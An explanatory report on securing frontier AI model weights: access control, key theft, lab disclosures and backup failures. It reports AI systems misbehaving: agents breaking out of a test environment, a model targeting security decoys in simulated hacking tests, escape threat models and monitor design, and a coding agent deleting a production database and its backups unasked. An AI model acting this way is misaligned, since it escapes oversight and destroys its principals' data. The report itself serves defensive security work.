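The method costs little. Long and colleagues measured the following on models of around a billion parameters or fewer:

| | Running the model | Training |
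|---|---|---|
| How often the weights changed | Every 30 seconds | Every 100 steps |
| Extra time | 3% | 1.6% |
| Extra accelerator memory | 10% | Less than 1% |

They also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched pieces. It started out no better than a random one, and retraining it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. If the same proportion held for GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million, a thief would still have to spend about $47 million. That would deter volunteers, but not a state with a billion-dollar budget, which would save up to 40% of the training cost.

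A thief who sees the same input pass through the model at two different times can still calculate how the old and new pieces fit together. Long and colleagues consider this easy to prevent, but a commercial service that starts every request with the same instructions would have to be careful. They tested the method only in simulations on single machines, and it assumes that most participants are honest. For training, the method also needs an algorithm that keeps only one running average per weight, such as Muon. The 8.6-billion-parameter run used a version of Adam, so Pluralis could not add the protection without changing how it trained the model.

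Serving a model from distant stages is also slow, because the data for each token has to pass through every stage in turn. With seven stages and a 20-millisecond delay on each link, including the one back to the first stage, a user would get at most about seven tokens a second. Petals, an earlier system for running models on volunteers' machines, reached about six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Distance causes much of this delay. If a laboratory split the model between two neighbouring buildings under separate administrators, the connection would add well under a millisecond, and a thief would have to break into both buildings.

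No frontier laboratory is known to train or serve its models the way Pluralis proposes. Pluralis wants to let strangers build a model together and share the income from it, which only works if none of them can take a usable copy of the weights. A frontier laboratory already owns its whole model and has reasons to keep it accessible. Its researchers need to examine the layers together, and it may have to withdraw a dangerous version quickly. Long and colleagues accept that nobody can fully inspect or switch off a model that no one holds in full.

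## Who can reach the weights, and what do laboratories disclose about it?

As far as outsiders know, frontier laboratories keep whole copies of their models, so the safety of each copy depends on who can open it. A laboratory controls access with software that checks every request for the weights. Wherever it stores the files, it can run one central system of checks for all its sites or a separate system at each site.

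### One request through a central system

Suppose an engineer has to copy our 2 TB model to a new data centre. At a laboratory that met RAND's SL3 benchmark, her request would go roughly like this:

1. She logs in from the internal network with a password and a physical security key. The identity service gives her a token, a signed statement of who she is, which other systems accept in place of a password.
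2. An access-control system checks that her role lets her copy weights. Her permission expires periodically, so she must have renewed it.
3. The security team reviews the request, and several people approve it, including a senior executive. Engineers call this multi-party authorisation.
4. The key management system checks the token and the approvals. It then releases the decryption key to the copying program, so the engineer never sees it.
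5. The program, which the security team has already examined, makes the approved number of copies and can do nothing else.
6. Each step adds an entry to a log that staff can extend but not edit.

Engineers usually encrypt each file with its own data key and then encrypt all the data keys with a master key, which never leaves the key management system. Anyone who can use the master key can open every copy. A laboratory can make a single copy unreadable, wherever it is stored, by deleting its data key, provided nobody has saved that key or the decrypted file.

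The second approver greatly reduces the risk from insiders. Take 20 people who can copy the weights, each with an illustrative 2% chance of being willing to steal them. If one person can act alone, the chance that the group includes a thief is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would only bring this down to 18%. If every copy needs two of the 20, a theft needs at least two thieves, and the chance of that is

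1 − 0.98^20 − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19 ≈ 6%

The two thieves would also have to find each other. But the calculation assumes that approvers read what they approve and that nobody can bypass them. RAND's examples of a bypass include an option that forces a change through and a second route to the same file that skips the usual tools. An intruder could also take over several employees' computers and use one to approve a change proposed from another. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights takes effect, so that an intruder cannot propose, approve and apply it overnight.

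Fine-tuning is harder to control than copying, because training code normally has full access to the weights. RAND suggests giving trusted researchers a forward function and a backward function. The forward function runs data through the model and returns the results of the last layer. The researcher's own code calculates how those results should change, and the backward function passes the corrections back through the model, so the researcher never handles the weights. But the laboratory can't let her choose freely what the function measures during training, because she could choose a measure equal to a single weight and collect the weights one at a time.

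### How many people

At SL3, RAND caps the number of people with each kind of access. The last two columns of the table are illustrative, and give the chance that a group of that size includes at least one thief:

| What a person can do | RAND's ceiling | If each is 2% likely to steal | If each is 0.1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run any code on the weights, with capped output | 100 | 87% | 9.5% |
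| Work directly on the weights in an isolated network | 50 | 64% | 4.9% |
| Make copies of the weights | 20 | 33% | 2.0% |

The ceilings are lowest for the kinds of access that would let one person take the most. If output caps work, the 87% in the first row is less alarming than it looks, because someone with capped output would need decades to smuggle out a large model. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such caps work. If they don't, a laboratory at the ceiling has up to 100 people who might be able to take the weights, in addition to the 20 who can copy them.

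Nevo doubts that a chief executive could trust even 50 employees at the 98% level, so a limit of 50 seems high for people who work directly on the weights, unless guards search them on the way out and a colleague is always present. No calculation can settle the right limit, because nobody can measure how likely an employee is to steal, but the difference between 20 people and 200 matters much more than that between 20 and 25.

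The ceilings also stay the same whatever the company's size, although RAND scales the security team to at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more. A laboratory with 4,000 employees would need 200 security staff but could still let only 20 people copy weights. The fixed limit of 20 seems right, since how often staff need to set up new copies by hand depends on the number of sites rather than the number of employees. The limit of 100 researchers may be much harder for a large company to keep to.

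RAND recommends that laboratories limit how many people can access the weights, rescreen those people every six months, and make it easy for staff to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

### The same request across several clouds

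If the new data centre belongs to a second cloud company, the laboratory will have two clouds, each with its own identity service, roles, key management system and logs. The laboratory could create separate staff accounts in each. A stolen account would then give access to only one cloud, but the laboratory would have to write its access rules separately for each.

Those rules can differ from the start. A "storage administrator" might be able to read files in one cloud but only move them in another, so a two-person rule that works in the first may leave a gap in the second. The rules diverge further when a team tightens them in the cloud it uses most and forgets the others.

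Old permissions also accumulate. If 30 people with access leave or change teams in a year, and each has permissions in four systems, somebody has to remove 120 permissions. Missing 2% would leave two or three open. RAND's rule that permissions must expire solves most of this problem, because a forgotten permission then ends automatically.

Anthropic had a mismatch of this kind in its safeguards against misuse, though it did not concern access to weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block the company's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosure. The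 Next Web also describes contractors at a vendor who obtained an API key, a credential for using models through the company's interface. That route stayed open for weeks, though nobody took any weights. A laboratory that can overlook a missing filter on one route for eleven months could also overlook a missing approval rule in one cloud.

The laboratory could have every cloud accept tokens from the laboratory's identity service instead of keeping separate accounts on each cloud. Each staff member would then have one account, and closing it would end their access to every cloud. The laboratory could also apply one set of rules to all the clouds. But a thief who took over the identity service could enter every cloud.

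Under either arrangement, the cloud company's administrators still control the machines, often the software layer that divides each machine among customers, and sometimes the key management system. The laboratory can keep its master key elsewhere, but a machine that serves the model still has to hold the decrypted weights in memory. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no third-party service to access the weights, and requires any supplier whose staff could reach them to have security as good as the laboratory's. Confidential computing makes these requirements easier to meet, within the limits described earlier.

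A cloud company's technicians have access to the systems that process the weights, but no permission to read the weights. A laboratory could reasonably class them as outsiders it must keep out, or as people its promise to protect weights from insiders does not cover. That promise is therefore hard to assess unless the laboratory says whether "insiders" includes these technicians. The difference matters a great deal for a model that runs in three clouds.

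A laboratory that builds its own data centres depends less on these technicians, but it has to do their employer's work itself. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its public security goals because it was building more of its own data centres.

### When one key opens every site

Microsoft's loss of a signing key is a well-documented example of what can go wrong with a central identity system. In May and June 2023, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, links the group to China.

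Storm-0558 had obtained one of the secret keys that Microsoft's identity system uses to sign the tokens it issues when people log in. The mail service accepts any token with a valid signature, so the group could forge tokens in other people's names without needing their passwords.

The theft did so much damage because of two earlier failures. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked seven years after its creation. Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert to tell staff when a key was too old.

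The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, which used a separate identity system from the one for businesses and governments. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a common service that listed the valid keys for both systems. But Microsoft had not properly updated the software that checked tokens, so some applications, including mail, accepted a token signed with either kind of key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that, because of this flaw, the stolen key gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

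The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June, because its security team had written an alert based on a detailed log of mailbox access. At the time, Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least a month before the discovery, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

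Microsoft invalidated the key in late June. Almost immediately, the group returned to sending its victims deceptive emails, which suggests that it had lost its other means of access. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had got the key. In September 2023 it published the most likely one, that a file saved after a software crash had contained the key. It later admitted that it had never found such a file. When the inquiry ended in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the theft had happened or whether the group had taken other keys.

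The mailboxes were spread over data centres in many countries, but this did not protect them from someone with a valid token. Replicas of a model would be just as exposed if every site trusted the same identity service. A thief who could forge tokens for that service could request a copy in one employee's name and approve it in two others'. The two-person rule would not stop this, because the thief could use the same stolen key to forge tokens for all three employees.

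A laboratory can prevent this by requiring each approver to sign the specific request with a physical security key, and by having the key management system check those signatures itself. The thief would then need the approvers' devices as well as the signing key. Egress limits would also help more than they could have helped Microsoft, because the 2 TB model is more than 300 times as large as 60,000 emails, which come to 6 GB at 100 KB each.

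Some laboratories rely on the same kind of service. In a 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that it built its identity management on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for businesses. Nothing public suggests that Storm-0558 reached OpenAI's models, and Microsoft has fixed the flaw. But a laboratory that uses a cloud company's identity service depends on that company to protect its signing keys, and the laboratory usually can't inspect how the company does so.

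Having more identity systems is not necessarily safer, because a laboratory may neglect one of them. Microsoft had two, and the intruders got in with a key from the older one, which it had neglected. It had automated key changes for businesses but not yet for consumers. A laboratory with a separate identity service in each of four clouds could easily make the same mistake. Central control also helped Microsoft recover, because invalidating one key shut the intruders out of every mailbox.

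A sensible compromise would be to run one identity service for ordinary work and a second, much smaller one for using the master key and copying weights. A flaw in the main service would then not give access to the weights, and if the second service had only about 20 users, the laboratory could check each of them carefully. The separation would work only if the two services had different administrators and signing keys, and neither accepted the other's tokens.

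### What laboratories say about their security

Most public information about access to weights comes from the laboratories' own claims about their current practices and promises about future ones. Outsiders have published very few checks of either.

Anthropic has published more about this than any other large laboratory. In 2025 it began to apply ASL-3, its standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and the systems that hold the weights have preliminary limits on outbound data. The accompanying report describes these measures as protection against non-state attackers, which is a much lower aim than SL5.

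The company went further in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company-wide security effort began in early April, when it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It had a new model, Mythos, that well-resourced attackers might want to steal, and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company says that it:

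- reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data
- set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless a rule allows it
- made internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate
- retired old infrastructure and some services that several teams had shared

Standing access is permission that a person has all the time, rather than for a single task. Reducing it is probably the most useful item on the list, because a thief who steals an account can use only the permissions it has at that moment. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the reduction. A cut from 1,000 accounts to 900 would fit the description, as would a cut to 20, but only the cut to 20 would meet RAND's ceiling for copying.

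Most of this work came before 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems from a third party's test environment. The company says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents, because internet access had been left open by mistake in the third party's environment.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with deadlines, so outsiders can follow the company's progress. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements meant to protect its weights and training. Readers can't judge the list in full because the company has removed details that might help attackers. Its full-time staff and board can see the unredacted version.

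The roadmap also records a change of view about isolated networks. In May 2026, the company doubted they were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security rules, mainly to measure how much the rules would slow its staff. It had not built matching physical protection, but it planned to soon put some systems for running models in isolated environments. These measures still fall well short of RAND's SL5, which requires guarded buildings as well as isolated software.

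Another prototype checks that a service's answers come from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that a saboteur had replaced the model, a change that access controls alone might miss. As part of this work, the company began to sign all internal traffic carrying model output, and found one rare, harmless error.

OpenAI has published less about weights in 2026, though it has described other defences in detail. In August, it warned that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and promised stronger protection against theft, especially through encryption of the weights, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company has reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated risky workloads. The isolation is designed to stop an intruder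 who takes over one workload from using it alone to reach the internet or another internal network.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating and described further work on training infrastructure and monitoring. It left more detail on security testing to the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. Neither post says where the company keeps its weights or how many people can reach them.

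In its 2024 post on research infrastructure, OpenAI was more specific about weights. It said that access to the storage holding them needed approval from more than one person, and that its network let data out only to listed destinations. Those are the right controls, but the post is more than two years old, and OpenAI has since started to serve its models from two more large clouds.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said less about specific controls. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended levels of protection on RAND's scale, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. A recommended level is easier to test than a vague promise, but it does not show what the company has achieved. Meta's 2025 framework would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk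 model to "a small number of experts", without giving the number. In its 2025 framework, xAI aimed for security that would stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models, similar to Anthropic's aim for ASL-3.

A laboratory has good reasons not to publish its floor plans, its software versions or the names of people with access. The reason for keeping secret how many people can copy the weights is less clear. A thief who learned that 20 people can copy them still wouldn't know who they are, and the public could compare the number with RAND's ceiling if it were published.

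### Outside checks

The European Commission now has the power to request information from AI companies. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests were the Commission's first regulatory step under the AI Act and followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

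The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, so the lack of a request doesn't show that the Commission was satisfied with a developer. Nor does receiving a request mean that the Commission suspects a breach. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and none of these accounts reports a finding. The Commission may learn exactly how each laboratory guards its weights but have to keep most of the answers confidential.

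Members of the US Congress have also asked questions. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office criticised Anthropic because the earliest of its incidents, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. The company did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concerns what models did in tests, but the delay also matters for theft, because a thief with three months can get around many egress limits.

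Anthropic plans to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of its incidents. Because the company says its internal security was not at fault, the review may reveal little about how weights are stored. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment of its own risks, thezvi points out that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of that assessment but had not. The public therefore still has to rely mainly on what the laboratories themselves say about their weights.

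### AI agents with staff credentials

RAND wrote its ceilings for people, but in 2026 AI agents do much of the work inside a laboratory, and they need credentials to read code, start training runs and open files. An agent working under an employee's account has all of that person's permissions, and the log records its actions under that person's name. A laboratory could therefore keep to the ceiling of 100 researchers while each of them ran ten agents, giving another 1,000 users access.

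Agents also read too fast for egress limits designed around human readers. RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour is generous for a person, but an agent that reads 1,000 tokens a second takes in about 14 MB an hour, 36 times as much. Raising the limit to match would let a thief copy the weights out 36 times as fast. A laboratory would do better to run the agent inside the protected system and let out only its conclusions, although the agent would then be working in the same system as the weights.

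Whether that is safe depends partly on the agent. Anthropic's list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe includes copying itself out of the company's control and setting up an unauthorised copy inside the company. Anthropic expects it would detect either. thezvi is unconvinced that it could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and points to tests in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before the company noticed. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but the tests are poor evidence of how secure its weight storage is, because they ran in an environment outside the company and without the safeguards that normally limit a model's hacking.

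Anthropic's August assessment, which covers events up to mid-July, includes a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi. ai.rud.is notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of agents.

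OpenAI now monitors its most capable models while they use tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Together they use about 20% as much computing as the activity they monitor. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These two steps can take an hour, while a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry away all 2 TB of our model in 27 minutes. Monitoring at this speed can therefore protect weights only if an egress limit slows the theft down.

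Blocking an action before it happens is safer than detecting it afterwards. Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that stops an agent's attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A laboratory could put the same kind of check in front of the key management system, where wrongly blocking an occasional request would do little harm.

Laboratories also test whether agents try to misuse their access. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI added decoys to a simulated hacking test to see whether a model would target the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test covers only one kind of misuse in a simulation, and a model might have behaved better because it recognised the test.

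RAND suggests setting a similar trap for human thieves by placing a fake copy of the weights, which nobody has reason to open, on a poorly protected server. Many experts think such decoys don't work. They may work better on agents, because a laboratory can run the same test thousands of times and nobody will warn the next agent, unless agents can leave each other messages.

The laboratory also has to decide whether an agent may act as the second approver. Anthropic already uses automated review for changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, and an automated reviewer can read every line without fatigue. But if the same model writes and reviews a change, a single flaw or deceptive input could compromise both the change and the review. As with the forged tokens in the Microsoft case, identities that appeared separate would have the same source. For copying weights, the approvers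 should therefore be people, as RAND's benchmark assumes, and each agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the employee who started it and an expiry time measured in hours.

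## What happens if the main store fails?

Access controls keep unauthorized people from getting the weights, but they can't recover data lost in a fire or deleted by mistake. The damage from a failure depends first on whether the data is temporarily unreachable or permanently lost.

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was affected by a Google Cloud outage that disrupted storage and the identity service together. According to GitLab's *Incident Review*, the problem hit all three of its zones equally, so staff couldn't move traffic to a healthy one. The outage was harder to assess because GitLab kept its performance data in Google's storage. Staff also couldn't open the company handbook and struggled to remember whom to contact and how. A laboratory in this position would still have its weights, but it might be unable to decrypt them until the identity service came back. It should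 keep its recovery instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the same cloud.

Engineers measure a failure by its recovery point and its recovery time. The recovery point is when the laboratory made its newest usable copy, and it loses all work done since then. The recovery time is how long it takes to get back to work. A short outage may destroy no data, while a fire can destroy weeks of work and take months to recover from.

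### The price of lost training

During a training run, an hour of lost work and an hour of waiting cost about the same, because the laboratory pays for the accelerators in both cases:

cost = accelerators × (hours of lost work + hours of waiting) × hourly price

Suppose our trillion-parameter model trains for 90 days on 16,000 accelerators, at an illustrative $4 per accelerator-hour. Real prices vary with the chip and the contract, and the results change in proportion to the price. The table also includes a larger cluster.

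| What the laboratory loses | 16,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $64,000 | $400,000 |
| One day | $1.5 million | $9.6 million |
| The whole 90-day run | $138 million | $864 million |

The $138 million is between the reported training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It excludes salaries and the cost of releasing a model three months late, which could exceed the cost of the accelerators.

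Ordinary breakdowns are cheap by comparison. With a checkpoint every 13 minutes, a crash destroys six and a half minutes of work on average, or about $7,000. If the shared store is destroyed, a daily copy at another site would limit the average loss to 12 hours of work, or about $770,000. Without a copy elsewhere, the laboratory would have to start the run again.

Sending one 14 TB checkpoint a day to the backup needs a steady 1.3 gigabits a second, which is modest for a data centre. But restoring the checkpoint at that speed would take a day and cost $1.5 million in idle accelerators. At 10 gigabits a second, it would take about three hours and cost $200,000. The laboratory therefore has to size the link for restoring checkpoints. These figures assume that it still has a cluster to restore to.

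### Distance

A backup is a copy that the laboratory keeps for recovery rather than daily work. It is independent if whatever destroys the main store can't reach it. That usually requires a separate site, a separate administrative domain, immutability (nobody can alter or delete the copy for a fixed period) and a restore that staff have tested. Five documented failures show why the first three matter, and a smaller case shows why restores need testing. None involved a frontier laboratory's weight store, so they are evidence of how storage fails but not of how often a laboratory's store would.

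On 26 September 2025, a battery exploded at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that the fire affected 647 systems and destroyed 96. One of the 96 was G-Drive, where 125,000 officials kept their working files. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that G-Drive held 858 TB and that the government judged the files difficult to recover because they had no backup.

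TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the other 95 systems had backups. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had a disaster recovery system, meaning a second system ready to take over. The reports are compatible, because a backup limits how much data an organisation loses, but staff still need working machines to restore it to.

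The South Korean government's G-Drive had no backup, reportedly because of its size. Our example run writes as much data as G-Drive held, 858 TB, in less than 14 hours of checkpoints. A laboratory therefore can't send every checkpoint to another site and has to choose which ones to protect.

A second building may also be too close to the first to escape the same disaster. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. On 1 March 2026, drone strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. AWS had designed the region to survive the loss of only one. Fire suppression systems also caused water damage in some places.

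At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to its Middle East cloud operations to take several months and advised customers to use remote backups to restore whatever they couldn't reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). By 6 May, the database company MongoDB was telling customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that data held only in AWS's Bahrain region could not be recovered.

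In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes the announcement, which doesn't give the amount lost. AWS said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses in Bahrain too.

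Customers with data in the worst-hit zone waited six months to learn that it was gone. A laboratory in the middle of a training run shouldn't wait to find out. If its newest off-site checkpoint is two days old, repeating those two days wastes less time than leaving the cluster idle for three in the hope of recovering a newer one. The danger could reach AI companies too. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned data centre complex in the Emirates, though nobody had signed a lease by September.

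### Separate control

Having data in two zones did not protect UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. In early 2023, Google's staff left one field blank when they used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund, so the software gave the private cloud a one-year term by default. In May 2024, after that term had ended, the software deleted everything in the private cloud across both zones. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system sent no warning because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested. The fund's online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

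Accounts differ on which backups survived. In an earlier joint statement, covered in iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*, UniSuper credited backups with "an additional service provider" for minimising its data loss. Google later credited backups in its own storage service, in the same region, together with another company's backup software. Neither account gives the amount of data lost. In both, the surviving copies were outside the private cloud that the software deleted. If Google's account is right, some nearby copies survived because a different service controlled them. But if the fault had deleted UniSuper's whole Google account, only a copy with another provider would have been safe.

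An AI agent caused a similar deletion in 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database and its attached backups with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the deletion seemed to have destroyed months of data.

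Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to Abdelwahab, nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the account. Railway's website held every deletion for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the database at once and also deleted its backups.

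Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data. Railway later restored all of it. Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, even for customers who haven't asked for them. PocketOS's own backup arrangements would not have been enough to prevent permanent data loss.

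A laboratory whose agents delete old checkpoints could have the same accident. The account that deletes files from the main store should therefore have no permissions in the backup store. Having the agent ask for confirmation is a weaker protection, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand when to ask.

### Protection from deletion

In December 2021, Kyoto University lost about 77 TB of research data from its supercomputer's storage because of a fault in the backup program. The university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that about 34 million files from 14 research groups were lost. The university could restore the files of ten groups from backups, but not those of the other four.

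The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had sent out an update to a script meant to delete old log files. The Stack reports that the faulty version deleted almost every file more than ten days old, and that the company accepted full responsibility.

A script like this could go unnoticed for longer at a laboratory because it leaves recent files intact. The current training run would continue from its newest checkpoints while the script deleted retired models and older checkpoints, which staff might not open for months.

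An immutable backup protects against this kind of mistake and against an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. Delayed deletion, which Railway now also applies to its older interface, gives weaker protection. The Kyoto script ran for 43 hours before staff stopped it, so a 48-hour delay would have left them less than five hours to rescue the first files. If the fault had begun on a Friday evening and nobody had looked until Monday, those files would already have been deleted.

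A longer period gives staff more time to notice a problem, but it uses more storage. Keeping one full checkpoint a day immutable for 90 days would take about 1.3 PB. The laboratory also couldn't delete any of these copies early, even if it discovered that the model was dangerous and wanted as few copies as possible. A month may be a sensible compromise for checkpoints, while finished weights that the laboratory means to keep for years can have a much longer period.

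### Restores that work

An intact backup is useless if it can't be restored. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a thread on Railway's support forum, describes a customer who had two safe backups from April 2026, which held only about 1.1 GB. Each attempt to restore one created a virtual disk that never connected to the database, and the system then removed the disk as unused.

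Restoring a 14 TB checkpoint can fail if the laboratory lacks the right key or a version of its software that can still read the file. If the new cluster has a different number of machines, the laboratory also has to divide the checkpoint into different shards. A proper test of the backup loads it on separate machines, runs a few training steps and compares the error rate with the one in the original training log. For finished weights, staff can give the restored model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with stored ones. Each test also measures the real recovery time, but it puts another decrypted copy of the model into use, so the test machines need the same protection as the main ones.

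The table shows which protection works against which failure:

| Failure | Another site | Another administrative domain | Immutability | Tested restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, flood or air strike | Yes, if it is far enough away | No | No | No |
| Stolen or misused administrator account | No | Yes | Yes, until the period ends | No |
| Faulty script or automatic expiry | No | Usually | Yes, unless it removes the whole account | No |
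| Lost key or unreadable backup | No | No | No | Yes, while the original still exists |

One copy can have all these protections. Staff could write 2 TB of encrypted weights to twenty 100 GB write-once discs, lock them in a distant vault under separate guards, and load them once a year to check that they still work. The discs would be slow to read, but that matters little for a copy that the laboratory hopes never to use. A daily backup of a running job needs a faster system, which is harder to isolate.

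### The conflict with secrecy

A thief could also steal the model from a vault of backup discs, so RAND's security levels restrict backups along with all other copies. SL3 requires joint approval for full copies, but this approval can cover a set number of them in advance, so an executive wouldn't have to sign off a new backup every day of a 90-day run.

SL5 makes it much harder to send a backup to another site. At RAND's limit of 50 GB a month, sending out the 2 TB of weights would take 40 months, and sending a full checkpoint would take 23 years. The limit doesn't apply to weights inside a sealed device, but until such devices exist, a laboratory that followed the benchmark strictly would have to keep all its backups inside the isolated network. If that network was in one building, a single disaster could destroy them all.

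The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is more practical here because it allows transfers between weight enclaves on encrypted drives. A second enclave in another city could therefore hold the backup.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster destroys the main store during the 90-day run. If the drives were delivered monthly, the laboratory would lose 15 days of work on average, compared with three and a half days if they were delivered weekly. Weekly deliveries would save nearly $18 million if the disaster happened, which is an expected saving of about $180,000. They would require about ten extra trips, so each extra trip is worth about $18,000. That might not cover the cost of armed guards, let alone the risk of robbery. For the cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each extra trip would be worth about $110,000, so weekly deliveries would be easier to justify.

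The conflict between security and recovery is sharper for keys. Most companies can restore access for an employee who loses a password, but RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any such route to the keys that protect weights. If the key is lost, RAND accepts that the data are "lost forever", and nobody can escalate a request for access. Otherwise, an intruder could get in by convincing a help desk that he had lost his key.

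RAND also puts the security of the weights well above availability at this level. Staff may not break a security rule even while the system is down. In RAND's example, they may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault. In our example, following the rule could cost $64,000 for every hour the cluster stood idle, and managers would be under great pressure to make an exception.

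A laboratory can lose a key without losing the model, however, if each copy of the weights has its own key. RAND evidently expects a laboratory to have more than one copy, since the benchmark refers to "all copies" of the weights. If each key has, for illustration, a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, using one key for all copies leaves a 1% chance of losing the model. Using separate keys for two copies, held by different people, reduces this to 0.01%. A thief could then target either key, but each would open only one copy.

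The laboratory could also split a key into three shares, any two of which are enough to reconstruct it. This would arguably be compatible with RAND's policy if combining shares were the only way to obtain the key, because there would be no second route with weaker checks. RAND doesn't discuss this arrangement, and a strict reader might still object that a spare share is a form of key recovery. Without some safeguard of this kind, the laboratory could lose a $138 million model if one of a few people made a mistake with one small device.

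### What deserves a backup

Finished weights are the easiest to back up because they take up very little storage, although the 2 TB file may be the product of the whole $138 million run. Released models need a separate backup less than other models do. If a model is running in dozens of data centres, many working copies would survive the loss of the main store, but the laboratory would need a secure way to read the weights back out of them. It may also have rounded the weights in those copies to save memory. Unreleased and retired models have no such copies. A company that has promised to preserve its retired models, as Anthropic has, should back them up even if they are obsolete, because training again would produce a different model.

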